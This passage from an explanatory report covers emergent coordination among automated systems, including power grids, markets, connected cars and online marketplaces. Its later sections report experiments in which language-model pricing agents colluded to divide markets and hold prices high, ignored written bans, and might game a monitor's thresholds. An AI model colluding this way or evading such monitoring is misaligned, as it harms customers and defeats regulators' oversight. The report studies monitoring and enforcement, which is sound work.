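In *Detection of Runtime Conflicts among Services in Smart Cities* (2016), Ma, Preum and colleagues applied eight imagined services to 61 days of real data from Aarhus, Denmark. On average, a service conflicted with another about 60% of the time. For example, a road safety service discouraged driving in bad weather while a taxi service sent extra cars to a concert. Yuan and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, disagree somewhat with this earlier work. They write that conflicts are infrequent among well-designed services and arise mainly when services or conditions change.

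The later view seems more plausible for established services, since their operators would probably notice a conflict that happened most of the time. The Aarhus data were real, but the services were imagined, so no operator could adjust them. The 2021 study also used recorded data from Aarhus and Chicago to check city requirements, without controlling any services there.

A project in Newark, New Jersey, came closer to a real test. Rutgers' *Harmony* describes it as a $2.3 million effort, running from 2020 to 2023, to reduce conflicts between the city's services. In the design, an operations centre would approve or reject the services' requests. According to Rutgers' *Case Study for Newark Services*, the team studied whether street cleaning conflicted with parking, events and construction, and built dashboards for city staff. These were useful first steps, but they did not test a watchdog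 that blocks live commands.

More recent proposals use language models. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025) describes CoLLMLight, which puts a language-model agent at each junction and links it with nearby agents. These agents were designed to cooperate as parts of one system, so coordinating them is easier than coordinating services from different departments.

In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) gave conflicting goals to two programs that control the same diesel generators and batteries on a local power network. During an expensive evening hour, the cost program would run the generators at 0.6 megawatts and discharge the batteries at 0.34 megawatts. The resilience program would save fuel and charge the batteries at 0.34 megawatts. A midpoint between the two plans would run the generators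 at 0.3 megawatts and leave the batteries idle.

A Claude agent negotiated for each program. In one trial, the agents agreed after five rounds to burn no diesel and discharge the batteries at about 0.24 megawatts. The resilience program is meant to minimise combined generator and battery output, so this met its goal better than a halfway compromise, which would have used 0.3 megawatts. The agreement left out the diesel generation in the cost program's plan but kept some of the battery discharge.

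The researchers also tried a fixed formula that averages the two requests and gives more weight to an agent that has moved closer to the previous average. In one trial with this formula, the resilience agent never switched from charging to discharging, and the agents had not agreed after ten rounds. Across 20 trials, negotiation and the formula produced similar average results. All the trials used the same simulated hour and synthetic data, so they don't show how the agents would handle a fault or an unfamiliar program.

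### Chargers and heaters that start together

Home devices can overload a power grid in much the same way as the two services exceed the noise limit. Each device follows its own rule correctly, but together they can draw more power than the grid can handle.

Suppose 1,000 homes each have a three-kilowatt water heater that runs for two hours a day. If the heaters start at random times, about 83 are on at any moment, using a total of about 250 kilowatts. If electricity becomes cheaper at midnight and every heater is programmed to start then, they use 3,000 kilowatts together. Buying heaters from different makers doesn't help if all of them follow the same tariff.

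If 100,000 seven-kilowatt car chargers start at midnight, demand jumps by 700 megawatts almost at once, and power stations or batteries have to respond just as quickly.

In Great Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require new private chargers to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before they start or change power level. Each charger must also be able to handle delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. The rule came into force on 30 June 2022 and covers chargers sold for homes and workplaces, but not heaters.

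With random delays of up to ten minutes, the 700 megawatts arrive at about 70 megawatts a minute, and raising the maximum delay to 30 minutes lowers that to about 23.

A short delay makes the rise more gradual but barely lowers the peak. If the cars need four hours to charge, they are all still charging at 12:10. The water heaters would also reach 3,000 kilowatts after a ten-minute delay. Spreading their start times over six hours would reduce the peak to about 1,000 kilowatts, but some homes would have to wait much longer for hot water.

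Another British rule may encourage chargers to start together. According to BSI's *Smart EV charging regulations requirements*, a charger's default hours must avoid 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays. This moves charging away from busy periods but makes 10 p.m. an obvious starting time. The random delay reduces the resulting jump in demand.

Owners can cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply if another system has already added an equivalent one or while a charger is helping to balance the grid by responding quickly. The second exception makes sense because a ten-minute wait could make the response useless, but it means the grid operator has to plan for those chargers' combined response.

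Chargers that follow a fixed tariff are not strictly an example of emergent coordination, because each would start at midnight even if all the others were unplugged. A tariff that responds to demand, however, can create feedback. If demand peaks at midnight and the supplier makes 2 a.m. the cheapest time, all the chargers may move to 2 a.m. and create a new peak.

### Solar inverters with one cut-off

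Germany faced a similar problem with electricity supply. The European grid runs at 50 hertz, and its frequency rises when power stations produce more than people use. German rules once required most small solar systems to disconnect immediately at 50.2 hertz. A single system disconnecting did no harm and even helped slightly by removing some of the surplus.

By the end of 2011, however, Germany had about 25 gigawatts of solar capacity, while the continental grid held reserves for a sudden loss of only three gigawatts. On a sunny day, a modest rise in frequency could have disconnected several times as much power as the reserves could replace, turning a surplus into a severe shortage. If the inverters had then all reconnected at once when the frequency returned to normal, the cycle could have started again.

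Something similar had already happened with wind power. On the night of 4 November 2006, the European grid split into three parts, and the frequency in the northeastern part rose well above 50.2 hertz. Wind turbines disconnected, then reconnected automatically while grid operators were still trying to reduce generation.

Inverters from different makers would have reacted at the same time because the rule gave them all the same threshold. Shared settings caused the danger here, although they would make radio channels fairer for cars from different makers.

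Under rules that took effect in 2012, new inverters reduce their output gradually, by 4% for each tenth of a hertz above 50.2. If solar systems are producing ten gigawatts and the frequency reaches 50.3 hertz, they now cut 0.4 gigawatts instead of all ten. This weakens the combined reaction, as a smaller $k$ does in the example of the two navigation apps.

A 2012 German regulation also required roughly 300,000 existing systems to be refitted with either a gradual reduction or cut-off frequencies that differed from one system to another. British chargers should be easier to adjust if ten minutes proves too short, because their maximum delay can be changed remotely.

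## Should monitoring sit with each operator or with the shared infrastructure?

Engineers could see the danger from Germany's solar inverters only by looking at the whole grid, but removing it required changes to the inverters. One organisation can therefore be responsible for detecting harmful joint behaviour and another for correcting it.

One position is that each operator should test its own system and answer for the results. The operator knows the system's goal, holds its code and data, and can change it. The CMA takes this approach in advising businesses that they may need to audit the data and methods behind their pricing tools, and that those using language models should consider testing different prompt wordings and adding explicit instructions not to collude. Fines of up to 10% of annual turnover give firms a reason to check.

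The opposing position, which favours infrastructure-level monitoring, is that joint behaviour is visible only where the systems interact, so the platform, exchange or network they share should watch for it. The two navigation apps in the earlier example would each pass their own tests and still cause growing swings in traffic together. Operators can't easily solve this by testing their programs against each other, because rivals that exchanged pricing code would create a new competition problem.

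Few regulators rely on a single approach. The CMA also screens markets for algorithmic collusion and offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels.

### Pausing the whole market

Stock exchanges have long used circuit breakers, which stop trading after a large fall in prices, as an infrastructure-level control. US exchanges stop trading shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall brings another 15-minute halt, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020.

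A circuit breaker uses only the price, so it works for any mix of programs without anyone having to establish who is selling or why. But it acts late, and in May 2010 the market-wide halt never took effect because the Dow fell about 9% and the threshold was then 10%.

US exchanges have since added limits for individual shares. Each share can trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, and if it stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to value a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading, which made them less willing to buy the fund as its price fell.

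A known threshold can also give traders a reason to sell sooner. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall and a closure for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Once the first halt ended, investors who feared being locked in had a reason to sell before the market reached the second threshold. The market closed early on two of the system's first four days, and regulators then suspended the system.

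### Recording every order

Investigators of the 2010 crash took almost five months to publish their full report, partly because no single record covered all the exchanges. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges to build one, the Consolidated Audit Trail, which became fully operational in 2024.

The audit trail records when a broker receives an order, where the broker sends it, and whether anyone changes, cancels or executes it. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), a central processor links these events so that regulators can follow an order from one firm to the next. An older system records only completed trades, which is not enough to investigate spoofing, for example, because the evidence is in cancelled orders.

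The record would help investigators distinguish programs that reacted to each other from programs that reacted to the same news. But it covers shares and options, not futures, so in 2010 it would have captured the arbitrage trades that spread the fall to shares but not the mutual fund company's sales of E-minis.

It also cannot stop a crash in progress. According to the law firm Katten's summary, *A Leaner CAT for 2026*, the organisation that runs it describes it as a historical record and not a real-time system. Even afterwards, the order of events can be uncertain. Under rules the SEC proposed in November 2026, most firms' clocks would have to be within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds, so the record might show a fast program's reaction before the trade that caused it.

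The audit trail has cost far more than the SEC expected:

| | Expected in 2016 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Events recorded per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion in 2024 |
| Annual cost | $55.8 million | Over $248 million in the 2025 budget, about $156 million in the 2026 budget |

Who should pay is still in dispute. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a funding plan that let exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, a two-year replacement splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange or other regulatory body involved, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

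The SEC proposed on 20 November 2026 to take over the audit trail. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that 29 exchanges and associations would give up control of it and that Congress would fund it. Brokers and exchanges would still report substantially the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

### Catching false messages between cars

Connected vehicles need a different kind of monitoring because one car's false message can make others brake. Each vehicle-to-everything (V2X) message carries a digital signature backed by a certificate, which proves that the sender is an authorised device, but an authorised car with a faulty sensor can still sign a wrong position.

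Receiving cars can check whether a message is plausible. A car travelling at 30 metres a second moves 3 metres between messages sent a tenth of a second apart, so if its reported position jumps by 30 metres, something is wrong. A receiver can also treat messages as suspect if two cars report occupying the same space.

A car that detects such an error can ignore the message and report it to a central authority. The authority compares reports from many cars before acting, because even an accurate check produces false alarms. With 200 cars in range, each sending ten messages a second, a check that is wrong once in 100,000 messages raises a false alarm about every 50 seconds.

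If the evidence is strong enough, the authority withdraws the sender's certificates. In the American design, it publishes a list that other cars use to reject them. European systems rely more on refusing to issue new certificates once the sender's short-lived ones expire.

5GAA (2022), an association of carmakers and telecoms companies, includes misbehaviour detection among the general mechanisms needed for manoeuvres such as cooperative lane merging. But research has concentrated on individual cars. Nayak and Barth (2025), in *The Role of Integrity Monitoring in Connected and Automated Vehicles*, reviewed methods for checking whether a vehicle can trust its own position. These methods calculate an upper bound on the position error and warn the vehicle if the bound exceeds a safe limit, which may be 20 centimetres for avoiding collisions. Nayak and Barth found few studies of how to do this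 when vehicles share data.

Plausibility checks also miss most emergent coordination. In a phantom jam, every car can report its position and speed correctly. To detect the jam, a traffic centre or roadside unit has to watch how speeds change along the whole line of cars.

### Changing which sellers shoppers see

An online marketplace can influence its sellers as well as monitor them, because it decides which offers shoppers see first. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest studied rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut prices.

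Suppose the marketplace in the earlier two-seller example displays only the cheaper seller and alternates between the two when their prices are equal. At a price of 1.93, each seller earns about 0.26 per potential customer on average, but one that cuts to 1.92 gets every display and earns 0.53. Retaliation is also harsher, because competition for the display would push the price down to cost. On balance, the rule raises the discount factor that sellers need to sustain high prices from about 0.39 to 0.52. Sellers that reprice often have discount factors far above 0.52, so this simple rule might achieve little.

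Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest simulated Q-learning sellers and found that a marketplace may have to take past behaviour into account and treat sellers unequally to lower prices. For example, it could let a seller that has cut its price keep the display even if the rival then matches the cut. In the extreme case, the seller keeps the display for as long as it doesn't raise its price. It then earns 0.53 in every period instead of 0.26, and undercutting is profitable no matter how patient the sellers are.

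The drawback is that shoppers see fewer products, but this may matter less than it seems when algorithms set the prices. Xu, Lee and Tan simulated pricing programs together with a marketplace's recommendation system, using Expedia hotel booking data to make customers' choices realistic. The Foster School of Business's *When AI Algorithms Conspire* reports that when the system tried to maximise shoppers' satisfaction, showing them more products could leave them worse off. Expensive offers stayed visible and some customers bought them, so the pricing programs learned to keep prices high.

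The same study raises doubts about leaving monitoring to marketplaces. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale has reason to promote expensive products. When the simulated recommendation system maximised revenue, sellers' programs learned they could charge more and still have the products displayed. Regulators may therefore need to check what a marketplace's recommendation system is designed to maximise.

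### Written bans and outside enforcement

Firms can easily follow the CMA's suggestion to add anti-collusion instructions. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether a written ban works. Two AI sellers repeatedly chose how much of two products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The sellers could raise their profits by dividing the market, each concentrating on one product.

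In one version the sellers had no rule, and in another their prompts forbade collusion and dividing the market. In the third, an outside program checked output and market shares each round and penalised signs of coordination. It first issued warnings, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a seller's profit for the round, with a minimum fine of $200. As a last resort it suspended the seller, typically for five rounds.

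The researchers ran each version 90 times and rated coordination from 0 (none) to 4 (severe):

| Sellers' models | No rule | Written ban | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok only | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT only | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini only | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
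| Average | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe coordination | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference to coordination, and two GPT sellers coordinated more with it than without it. Outside enforcement reduced coordination in every pairing. Without a rule, pairs of models from different providers coordinated about as much as pairs of identical models, and enforcement worked about as well on them.

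In theory, enforcement deters coordination if $pS \ge \Delta\pi$, where $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit per round from coordinating, $p$ is the chance that the monitor detects the coordination, and $S$ is the expected loss from the penalty. If coordination earns an extra $100 a round and the monitor has a 25% chance of detecting it, the penalty has to cost at least $400. A written ban with no penalty fails this condition because $S$ is zero.

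The experiment may overstate the benefit to customers because the rating uses the same market features that the enforcement program watches: how concentrated each product's sales are and how much each seller specialises. A seller could avoid fines by producing a more even mix without lowering its prices. Profits also fell under enforcement, but fines account for some of the drop. The researchers acknowledge that sellers might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

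*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, from September 2026, tested remedies where two DeepSeek sellers set prices. The remedies were a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market, a hidden penalty that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, and a third seller that set prices at random around the old competitive price. With the prompt that stressed profitability, the results were:

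| Remedy | Average price | Index from prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −0.37 |

The last index uses a lower competitive price, about 1.38, because a third seller adds competition. Some of that remedy's effect therefore comes from ordinary competition, not from a breakdown of coordination.

The warning had a larger effect here than the written ban had in the other experiment. A statement that someone is watching may affect sellers more than a rule with no apparent enforcement, but the two experiments also used different markets and models. With only seven runs of each combination of prompt and remedy, the exact figures are uncertain.

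The sellers never learned how the hidden penalty worked. They saw only that their profits were lower, and their written plans contained no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator. An outside authority can therefore influence a program without access to its instructions. But the simulated regulator had the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which a real one would have to estimate from incomplete data on costs and demand.

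### Monitoring total trades

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a financial market in which AI advisers manage clients' savings. Each adviser forms a view on 20 US shares and adjusts the client's holdings. Automatic rules then limit risk, for example by selling when prices become more volatile or halving a client's holdings after a 15% loss. In the main case, the advisers control 5% of the market, and about 80% of clients use advisers built on one company's model.

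Kohli measured extreme losses as the five-day market fall that the advisers' own trading caused in the worst 1% of cases. The simulation then compared several ways to reduce them:

| Change | Effect on extreme losses |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular AI providers | +0.2% |
| Orders spread over five days | −24% |
| A breaker that caps the advisers' trading under stress | −35% |
| Risk rules that vary between clients | −52% |
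| Slower orders, breaker and varied rules together | −63% |

Synchronised automation, not shared models, drove market-wide selling. Advisers with the same opinion mostly moved money from one share to another, while the risk rules triggered selling across the whole market. The breaker limited trading on about 15% of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1% with the other two changes.

A model's mistake did more damage when the model was widely shared. The market fell by about 1.05% when false information reached only the dominant provider, and by 0.19% when it reached one of ten equal providers.

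This is one simulation, and its conclusion about providers depends on the advisers making fairly small adjustments around a fixed plan for each client. If real AI advisers all told clients to leave the stock market after the same news, shared models could cause much more selling. Kohli also leaves out traders who might anticipate the advisers' sales and make a fall either smaller or larger.

Kohli's fragility index estimates this risk from the advisers' combined trades. In hundredths of a percent, it is

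$$\text{FI} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{Y\sigma\sqrt{s}}{1-\kappa}$$

where $Y$ measures how strongly trades move prices, $\sigma$ is the market's daily volatility, $s$ is the typical variation in the advisers' combined daily trading as a share of market volume, and $\kappa$ is the strength of feedback. If $\kappa$ is 0.2, a 1% fall triggers sales that lower prices by another 0.2%, then 0.04%, and so on, for a total of 1.25%. With $Y = 1$, volatility of 1% and $s$ of 4%, the index is 25, or a quarter of a percent.

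Kohli tested the index on 240 generated markets with different settings, calculating it from the first half of each market's history to forecast extreme losses in the second half. In markets held back for testing, the forecasts explained 56% of the variation in losses on a logarithmic scale (R-squared 0.56), while the concentration of AI providers explained none. The typical error was still large, at 0.39 percentage points against a median loss of 0.87%. Leaving out the feedback term made no difference to accuracy, so the index was mainly measuring how much the advisers traded together in a volatile market.

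Kohli's model also generated the markets used for the test, so the result justifies collecting the data but not yet using the index to set limits.

Operators also have to carry out some of the remedies. A central authority can run the circuit breaker, but the platforms have to slow their orders and vary their risk rules.

### Privacy and cost

Monitoring shared infrastructure usually means collecting data from many people in one place. The original plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail included customers' names, addresses and dates of birth. Trade groups have warned of "Orwellian" threats to investors' privacy, according to PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups*.

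Since January 2026, the audit trail no longer has to hold such details. Regulators can still follow a customer's trades across brokers through a code, but they have to ask a broker for the customer's name. Connected cars use a similar separation. They change certificates often so that strangers cannot track them, and in the American design several organisations have to cooperate to link a car's certificates.

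Kohli's index needs even less, because it uses only totals. Suppose clients of platform A sell 30 shares, those of B buy 10 and those of C sell 20. Each pair of platforms agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own. With sales counted as negative, the platforms might then report +15, +34 and −89. These figures reveal nothing useful separately, but they add up to the true total of −40. A little random noise hides any one client's contribution.

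With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered Kohli's breaker on an extra 23% of days, but with 10 million clients it caused no extra triggers. This method therefore suits large markets better than a small town's landlords or petrol stations.

Totals also cost less to store than a record of every order. But they don't show who started a fall or whether someone placed orders intending to cancel them. An authority could monitor totals continuously and request detailed records only when something looked wrong.

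### False alarms and harmless coordination

Harmful coordination may be rare, in which case even a good detector can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose 100 of 10,000 local markets are coordinating, and a screening program flags 90% of those but also 5% of the rest. It produces 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones. An authority that fined the firms in every flagged market would mostly punish firms that weren't coordinating. The CMA says its screening tools supplement rather than replace legal and economic analysis.

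A cautious monitor can miss real coordination. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their thresholds to avoid false alarms and accepted that the program would miss some coordination in the early rounds. One of the program's signals was that sellers changed output in the same direction at the same time. Competing sellers would also do this if demand rose, so such a signal needs supporting evidence.

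Detecting coordination correctly does not settle whether it is harmful. Cars that slow down gently together can prevent a jam, and Kohli's risk rules protect individual clients but cause trouble when everyone follows them at once. Harm is easiest to judge where there is a physical limit, such as the grid's reserve capacity or the combined emissions that CityGuard checks. Prices have no such limit, so a regulator has to estimate what they would have been under competition. Operators' evidence is most useful here, because their code and instructions can help show why a program kept its price high.

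### When published data help rivals coordinate

Monitoring can also create the problem it was meant to prevent. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that better-informed buyers would increase competition. Within a year, average prices had risen by 15% to 20%. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard attributed the increase to reduced competition, because firms could now see discounts their rivals had kept secret. Pricing software would have made it even easier for firms to track their rivals' prices, as it may with Germany's public petrol prices.

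Publishing averages after a delay reduces this danger. Buyers can still see whether a market is becoming expensive, but a seller can't identify and punish the rival that cut its price last week. Restricting detailed data to regulators is safer, though it prevents outside researchers from checking the regulators' conclusions.

Publishing a measure of market risk could be dangerous too. If investors sold whenever Kohli's index rose, they could cause the fall it was meant to forecast. If platforms could see that the advisers' total trading was nearing the breaker's threshold, they would have a reason to sell before the cap took effect, much as investors in China did in 2016. The authority could avoid this by keeping the running total secret until the breaker was active, but platforms would still need to know the rule in advance so that their programs could handle the cap.
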